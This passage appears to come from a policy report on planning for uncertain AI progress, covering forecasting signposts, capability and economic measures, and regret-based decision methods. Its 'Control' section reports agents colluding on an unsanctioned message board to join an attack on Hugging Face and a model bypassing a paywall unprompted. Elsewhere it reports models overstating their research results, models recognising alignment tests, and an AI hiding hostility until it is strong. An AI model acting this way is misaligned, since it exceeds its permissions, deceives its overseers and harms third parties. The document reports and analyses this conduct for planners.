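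After a quick screening of all 75 questions, eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the chosen ones. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among those with later dates, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

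Even the good questions would remove little uncertainty. The best would remove, on average, about 6 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, the next best less than 4 percent, and the best popular question about 0.3 percent. The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would fail. A yes would be informative but a poor warning, because it could leave little time to act, and the value of information doesn't take that into account.

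The top-ranked question for 2030, among both the superforecasters and 11 experts who were more worried about AI, was a more practical one about whether AI systems somewhere would block large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting, moving around or doing similar basic activities. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' average estimate about 13 times, from 0.25 percent to roughly 3 percent, and nearly double the experts', from 17 percent to roughly 32 percent. The two groups' estimates can therefore remain far apart even after a signpost that both accept.

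These rankings are fragile. One enthusiastic respondent did much to raise the top question for 2030, and for every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. As a check, the researchers included a question about AI making purchases by itself, picked at random from those that had done badly in the screening. The experts ranked it second for 2030, so the screening may well have discarded questions that were better than some it kept.

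Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as lightning strikes. Nobody will know until the questions resolve whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

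The labour ministry's question about adoption involves less extreme probabilities than questions about extinction, so the method may suit it better. The ministry could also keep the cost down by interviewing a few employers and union officials and writing one or two questions from each interview, much as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for future work.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Planners need a starting probability for each future to apply Bayes' rule, but the British government and the OECD declined to give any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents the OECD's four scenarios and calls all of them plausible. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time on precise probabilities and more on futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They point out that armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it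 is.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write scenarios, then give each one a set of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. For a scenario of fast AI adoption, the ministry might ask whether insurance claims jobs will fall by a tenth within a year, whether regulators will let AI reject a claim without human review, and whether insurers will hire fewer graduates. If the probabilities keep rising, the ministry has some warning before any of these events happens. It must not treat the three increases as independent evidence, though, since the same piece of news could cause all of them.

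The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts assigned probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, which left about half for moderate progress.

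The institute first published these figures as probabilities, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The two can differ a lot, just as a candidate predicted to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, while some panellists thought AI had already made that much progress.

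In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance and slow progress 39 percent. More important for the labour ministry than these odds, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how soon such AI would arrive. Even the best signposts of AI ability would leave most of that disagreement in place.

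In the panel's more recent surveys, experts forecast what would happen under the slow and rapid progress scenarios, and their answers can help planners choose signposts. Experts in the ninth survey expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. The gap in 2026 is too small to be a clear signal, and even in 2031 a figure between the two would be hard to interpret. The tenth survey, conducted in June and July 2026, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Its experts expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat however fast AI advanced, so if they are right, it would be useless as a signpost.

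People who think such numbers mislead can point to a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, cites a 2019 AI forecasting tournament in which the Metaculus community only narrowly beat chance. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. METR published a result of just over three hours before the survey had closed. A probability also sounds more exact than the judgement behind it, and an official who reads "23 percent" may forget how much the figure depended on the question's wording.

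But even Convergence Analysis, which favours scenarios, accepts that a minister still has to weigh the futures against one another. Stated probabilities at least let people find their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine learning researchers at first underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but did better by the second year. Superforecasters kept underestimating it, which is a reason not to rely on them alone when choosing signposts.

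The ministry can avoid part of this dispute by asking forecasters only how likely each signpost is in each future. The ratio of those likelihoods determines how strong a signpost is, and it doesn't depend on the starting odds. AI may eventually make these estimates easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that whether they can also answer conditional questions like these remains an open problem.

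Officials can then apply the ratio to a range of starting estimates. Suppose they put the chance of fast adoption at anything from 10 to 50 percent, and all agree that the payment system is worth building if the chance is above 25 percent. At first the most sceptical would object, but the insurer's switch, with its ratio of 4, would raise the estimates to between 31 and 80 percent, and everyone would agree to build it.

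## Which trajectory do the signposts point to at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, measures of AI capability are still rising fast, while measures of AI's economic effect are changing slowly. This pattern is close to the labour ministry's slow future, but it may not last. AI now seems to be speeding up AI research, and researchers disagree about whether that speed-up will grow.

### Capability

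METR estimates time horizons by paying skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recording how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at half, but the agent's chance on individual tasks of that length can be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

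The horizon reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer and more open-ended tasks for a November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

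The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could actually be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

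Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI has almost as much trouble with tasks that take people two minutes as with those that take 30. About three of the seven and a half doublings between March 2024 and February 2026 fell within that range, so the horizon overstates how much AI improved early in the period.

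The biggest doubts concern ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolated METR horizons at an 80 percent success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR figures from another index, and Redwood Research had earlier put the gap inside AI companies at only two to three times. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did.

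The other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain is roughly four months of progress.

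The index can mislead because companies train their models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of its four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has neglected such conditions.

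Both measures favour continued or accelerating progress over a slowdown. A planner shouldn't count them as two independent signs, because both reward the checkable tasks that companies have focused on in training.

### Investment, computing power and pretraining loss

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. About 93 percent came from data centres. Customers have already bought these chips, so a shortage of computing power is less likely to stop progress in the next year or so. The sales are weaker evidence about later years, since investment also looks strong just before a bust.

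Revenue growth at the AI companies seems to be accelerating too. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's did.

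*Pretraining loss* is a more direct measure of what the computing power achieves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the loss on a different scale, on which 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely pieces. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that developers would use the measure to compare progress and set shared safety standards.

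In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

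This looks like strong evidence of acceleration, but the steep part covers less than ten months at one company. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should stay steep if AI-assisted research is the main cause.

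Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

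The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but broader capability scores didn't. METR's researchers hypothesised in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody explains the mismatch, the fall in loss is a weaker sign of acceleration than the sevenfold figure makes it seem.

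### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

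Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is very uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

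If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total rises from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, output in a standard economic model is proportional to the square root of researchers' time, so tripling output takes nine times as much of their time. Good ideas also become harder to find, and Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

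Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI speeds them up by a factor of about 12, but Tadepalli pointed out that OpenAI researchers' answers implied a factor of only about 1.3. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa derived a lower limit of about two from Anthropic's report that its staff now contribute eight times as much code per day. Under Cotra's first set of assumptions, researchers who worked twice as fast would raise overall progress by only about 20 percent. So if the true figure is near two, either the assumptions are wrong or AI explains much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

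The acceleration can also be explained without help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's best scores haven't sped up on two separate occasions. Anthropic may have made the same one-off change a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now.

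Public data may not quickly show whether AI progress has accelerated. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. A government that relies on released models will therefore see an acceleration late.

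In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a more demanding test, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

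One task isn't enough to judge how good AI is at research, but the result is compatible with METR's. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try. For the speed-up to keep growing, AI would probably have to take over more of those decisions.

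Sarma and colleagues suggested two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first has arguably happened for projects that are easy to check. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on such tasks are 20 times as long as METR's, which would make them six working weeks rather than 12 hours. Outsiders can't tell whether the second has happened, because METR's 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. Anthropic has since declared, based on the progress it expects, that it has met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

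### Economic effect

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is rising gradually. The share among computing and publishing firms is above 60 percent. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit from AI, the same share as before.

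These figures point to slow adoption, but they count users and give little information about what AI does for them. An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot and one that hands its whole claims department over to AI each count as one business using AI. The labour ministry could therefore miss rapid change inside firms that adopted AI years earlier.

Employment studies from 2025 produced mixed results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Employers may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, so both results could be correct. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

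Productivity is also becoming harder to measure. After the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, METR began a larger one in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the new data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who rely on AI most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate AI's benefits.

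In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI across the American economy "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the effects of the stock market boom. This gain came from spending on AI and would have occurred even if nobody had found a use for the data centres.

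### Control

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The most serious was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Other companies have had incidents too. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts during an internal project at Anthropic, without being asked to.

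This signpost is more relevant to security than to speed. In the British scenarios, such incidents fit Open Frontier and Take-Off better than the three scenarios with high security scores. But the number of incidents can rise because companies run more agents, detect a larger share of incidents or publish more of those they detect, and it can fall because monitoring fails. A rate, such as serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, would be much more useful but would still depend on honest and complete reporting.

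Tests before release can't fully replace such records. METR's researchers found that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently in real use.

### Why fast progress and slow effects can both be true

Suppose an insurance clerk spends 30 percent of the working day reading documents and the rest phoning customers, resolving exceptions and obtaining approvals. If AI reads ten times as fast as the clerk, 100 minutes of work take 73. If a later model reads a hundred times as fast as the clerk, the same work takes about 70. The second model is a great technical advance but saves less than three more minutes. The insurer gains much more if it changes the other 70 percent of the job, which may require new software, new liability rules and customers who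 will accept a machine's decision.

If only a quarter of insurers use the first model, the average time saved across the industry is about 7 percent. Early costs can hide even this saving, because firms have to keep paying their clerks while they buy the systems and learn to use them.

METR's tasks omit much of what slows adoption. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor who knows little about the project could do in two hours. Most jobs depend on knowing the firm and dealing with other people.

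AI companies face fewer of these obstacles in their own research. They build the tools themselves, can measure many of the results and don't need a customer's permission to let an agent try something. AI could therefore greatly speed up AI research before it changes work in an insurance office, which makes research a good early signpost for capability but a poor one for jobs.

### What each side expects next

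In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did. They say that inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits. Firms, workers and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so even impressive methods may take decades to transform the economy. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

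People who expect rapid acceleration think AI research will keep speeding itself up. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Neither side has published predictions for exactly the same measures, but their arguments imply roughly the following for the next year or two.

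| Signpost | Late 2026 | Normal technology | Rapid acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress, compared with the period before October 2025 | About 2 times | Stays near 2 or falls | Rises well above 2 |
| AI inventing a training method without human help | At most 15 percent of the human gain, by models new to the method | People still choose the direction | AI matches or beats people |
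| US businesses using AI | About a quarter | Rises gradually | Rises gradually at first |
| Difficult insurance claims that no person reviews | No good public figure | Remain rare | Become common soon after AI can handle them |

The third row can't distinguish between the two views, because both allow for gradual growth. The first two rows would show whether AI is speeding up its own research. If Anthropic's pace were still about twice the old one at the end of 2027, the case for a runaway acceleration would be much weaker. If it had reached four times the old pace, and other developers' public models showed the same pattern, nostalgebraist's explanation of a one-off change would no longer be enough.

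But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much faster AI research and still expect decades of slow adoption. The labour ministry could best distinguish the two views by tracking how soon ordinary firms stop reviewing AI's work on tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to detect. It could ask insurers every quarter what share of disputed or unusual claims they settle without human review, and set a deadline of, say, two years after AI matches experienced staff in independent tests. If the share is still tiny by then, the ministry should put more weight on slow adoption, however high the benchmark scores have risen.

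## Which actions make sense before the futures can be told apart?

Even good signposts can take years to distinguish a slow future from a fast one, and some decisions must be made before then. Planners can still compare actions by how badly each would turn out in every future they take seriously.

### Regret

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies towards the most capable AI systems: wait, build capacity, or restrict AI development now. Building capacity means hiring people who can evaluate these systems and preparing ways to respond to what they find. The costs below are invented and include spending, lost benefits and harm from AI.

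| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Each policy is the best option in one future. The *regret* of a policy in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available policy in that future. If progress accelerates, waiting has a loss of 100 and restriction, the best policy, has a loss of 20, so the regret of waiting is 80.

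| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerating progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician L. J. Savage, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is building capacity, whose largest regret is 30.

If evaluators would struggle to keep up with accelerating AI, building capacity might cost 70 in that future instead of 50. Its largest regret would then rise to 50, and restriction would become the preferred choice, with a largest regret of 40. The choice switches at a cost of 60, so it depends on how useful an evaluation office would be during an acceleration, which nobody has experienced. An official who favours restriction could get that result by arguing for a higher estimate of this one cost.

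The other figures hardly affect the choice. Building capacity would still be the best option whether the loss from waiting in the accelerating future were 60 or 5,000. Officials should therefore find out which inputs could reverse the choice before they argue about any of them. Here they would learn more by testing how quickly evaluators can assess a new model than by debating exactly how bad it would be to do nothing.

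### Running plans through thousands of futures

Three futures are too few to expose most of a plan's weaknesses. In *robust decision making*, the method that Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, analysts list the possible policies, the unknowns and several measures of success, since people value different things. They use a computer model linking these to test the policies in many futures, look for futures in which the leading policy has high regret, revise the policy and repeat.

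Their test case, the economy and environment of the twenty-first century, used a simple model of a rich North and a poor South. One of the main unknowns was how fast pollution per unit of economic output would fall. The analysis went through three rounds:

1. The researchers tried 16 fixed policies. One of them, which sped up the fall in pollution by one percentage point a year, looked good when they considered only the North's welfare. It did badly in many futures when they also counted the South and the environment. A crash programme did better in those futures but wasted money where the problem largely solved itself. Every fixed policy failed badly on at least one measure.
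2. They replaced the fixed policies with targets. Under one of these, governments adjusted their measures every year to stop emissions per unit of output from rising, and at first it looked robust. The computer then found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and keeping to the target wrecked the Southern economy.
3. They kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1 percent of GDP. This policy, "Safety Valve", had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

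The researchers used probabilities only at this point. They calculated how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be for another policy to do better than Safety Valve, rather than estimating how likely those futures were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any of the other futures, which gives the 51 together a chance of roughly 18 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can accept Safety Valve without settling on an exact number. When the researchers added sudden technological advances to the model, the necessary ratio fell to five.

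The same calculation works for the three AI policies. If slow and continued progress are equally likely, restriction has a lower average cost than building capacity only when the chance of acceleration is above 40 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 35 percent could therefore both choose to build capacity. If building capacity costs 70 in an acceleration, the threshold falls to about 29 percent.

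Lempert and colleagues didn't offer Safety Valve as policy advice. Their model left out education, for example, and Safety Valve's worst future depended on Southern leaders who cared nothing about human health. But the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states later applied the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people.

The analysts combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating assumptions into 23,508 futures, and simulated each one month by month to 2060. One test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Existing management was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so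 the danger didn't depend on an unusual climate forecast.

The study then compared four packages of measures such as desalination, water recycling and conservation. One package emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. The third contained only the measures that appeared in both, and the fourth contained every measure that appeared in either. In AI planning, people who fear extinction and people who fear overregulation could similarly each list the measures they would adopt, and a government could start with the measures on both lists.

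### Four kinds of action

Planners can combine four kinds of action, and the table gives an AI example of each.

| Kind of action | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Does acceptably well in most futures | A government hires people who can test the most capable models |
| Contingent | Waits, fully prepared, for a particular future | Officials draft an order to suspend access to any model that tests show can help make a pathogen |
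| Hedging | Limits the damage if an assumption fails | A hospital keeps the staff and procedures it needs to work for a week without AI |
| Shaping | Makes a future more or less likely | Governments pay for research on keeping AI under human control |

An action can be of more than one kind, because "robust" and "contingent" describe when it is worth taking, while "hedging" and "shaping" describe its purpose. The labour ministry's payment system, for example, is a hedge that may also be cheap enough to be robust.

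Shaping actions are a problem for the regret table, which assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect which future arrives. Restricting AI development, for example, might prevent the acceleration. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, mentions the usual advice from decision theory to define states of the world so that they don't depend on the action. The third column should therefore describe a world in which AI *would* accelerate if nobody intervened. The entry for restriction in that column can then include the chance that it fails to slow AI down.

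### Should governments plan for early arrival?

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Some are worth having whether that happens in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI, ways of tracking its progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies depend on the expected timing. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AI is expected to reach that point early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is expected to take longer.

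They would keep supporting research, training and infrastructure regardless of the latest forecasts, because such programmes take years to mature and repeatedly stopping and restarting them is expensive. For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government loses some money if it builds a testing laboratory too early but may have no defence against a dangerous model if it builds one too late.

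The same reasoning supports planning for early arrival more generally. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If governments prepare and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have trained experts and built monitoring systems somewhat early, but can still use them.

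But preparation uses money and attention that could go to present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and hold back AI that would help defenders. Nobody can count the research that such rules discourage, so the harm is easy to underestimate. A terrible enough possibility can also seem to justify almost any expense.

These two cases are partly about different actions. The argument for early preparation is most convincing for testing laboratories and trained staff, while most of the costs in the opposing case come from regulation. A government can accept both arguments by building capacity without restricting AI. They conflict directly only when someone uses the possibility of early arrival to justify restriction. The government then has to judge how likely an acceleration is and how well restriction would work.

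Sarma and colleagues also favour actions that are useful in many futures, but they admit that many of their recommended preparations wouldn't be ready in time if human-level AI arrived between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to overtake the best human research teams in 2027. The labour ministry's payment system takes two years to build, so it would be useless if mass redundancies came within one year, however cheap it was. The ministry should also prepare a cruder scheme that it could have working in a few months, such as flat payments through the existing tax system.

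### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should aim mainly for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it instead of relying on predictions of which harms will occur. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, secure critical infrastructure and help defenders use AI.

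The main alternative they criticise is nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that it becomes harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies, so one failure can do more damage. A policy that might help against superintelligence could therefore make the world more fragile if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience measures should be useful in either case. They also point out, in a passage Sarma and colleagues draw on, that a model's test results don't by themselves show that attackers will gain an advantage, because attackers also face practical obstacles.

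Those who expect superintelligence reply that resilience depends on surviving a failure and learning from it. An insurer that loses money to AI-assisted fraud can tighten its checks, but no one would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. At the pace of research in *AI 2027*, AI could also make what would ordinarily be years of progress while people repaired a single weakness. And a hostile system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the small failures that people were supposed to learn from might never happen.

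Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that an AI system would quickly gain so much power. They expect people to keep control over what AI is allowed to do, and better AI to help defenders as well as attackers. Their argument is persuasive for fraud and most cyberattacks, but weaker for a system that its own developers can't control, because the defenders' AI might have the same fault.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI could cause irreversible harm before smaller failures revealed the danger. The record of past technologies cannot settle that, but both sides can still support many of the same measures. Someone who fears extinction has no reason to oppose better protection for hospitals or whistleblowers. Such resilience measures are therefore good candidates for robust action, but a government that adopts them still has to decide whether to restrict AI as well. The two sides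 would probably disagree about a ban on open-weight models, for example, since it would take the models away from defenders as well as attackers.

### Does regret give too much weight to extreme cases?

Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future in which building capacity costs 1,000 and restriction costs 200. The largest regret of building capacity rises from 30 to 800, so the rule now selects restriction. Because the rule does not use probabilities, it would make the same choice whether the new future had a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. But at one in a thousand, the new future would raise the average cost of building capacity, relative to restriction, by only 0.8.

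Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the original table also included a complete freeze on AI, which costs 90, 60 and 5 in the three futures. The freeze is a poor choice because its largest regret is 90. But it lowers the best cost in the accelerating future from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret of building capacity to 45. The largest regret of restriction stays at 40, so restriction now ranks first.

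Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, that participants can manipulate it by lying about how much weight they give each future, and that it doesn't reflect how many people hold a view. They therefore look at regret across the whole range of futures and values, and ask at the end how likely the bad cases would have to be to change the decision.

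This remedy works well when the losses are limited, but less well for human extinction, which some people consider millions of times worse than any other outcome in the table. Their threshold probability would be tiny, and others would find it absurd. Officials could use the calculation to see exactly what they disagree about, but they would still have to decide how much such a loss should count.

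### Does the choice of futures decide the answer?

The choice of scenarios can change which action looks best. If the government drops the slow future from the original table, the largest regret of restriction falls from 40 to 10, and restriction beats building capacity. The British health department similarly left both slow scenarios out of its exercise. Lempert and colleagues found the same weakness in a well-known set of three environmental scenarios. One of their fixed policies did well in all three but failed badly when they slightly changed the assumptions behind one scenario.

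Their remedy is to generate a very large and varied set of futures and to include doubtful ones at first, since an analyst can remove an impossible future later but may never notice a missing one. This makes it harder to rig the result by choosing convenient stories, but analysts still influence it by choosing the unknowns and the range of each. Safety Valve failed in about 2 percent of the futures tested, but a different sample could have given 1 percent or 10 percent.

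Helgeson describes another approach, which begins with a plan and works backwards to the conditions in which it would fail. In an example based on the reservoirs that supply Boston, analysts asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would leave less than a 95 percent chance of meeting a year's demand for water. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the region was to become too dry, instead of predicting its climate in detail.

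The labour ministry could do the same. If its payment system can handle 200,000 claims a month, it should ask what combinations of job losses and rehiring would produce more than that. It would no longer need to decide in advance which AI scenarios to include. The drawback is that 210,000 claims and two million both count as failure, although the first would cause delays and the second might bring down the government. The boundary between success and failure also applies only to this payment system, so a different one would need a new analysis.

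### How far have planners applied this to AI?

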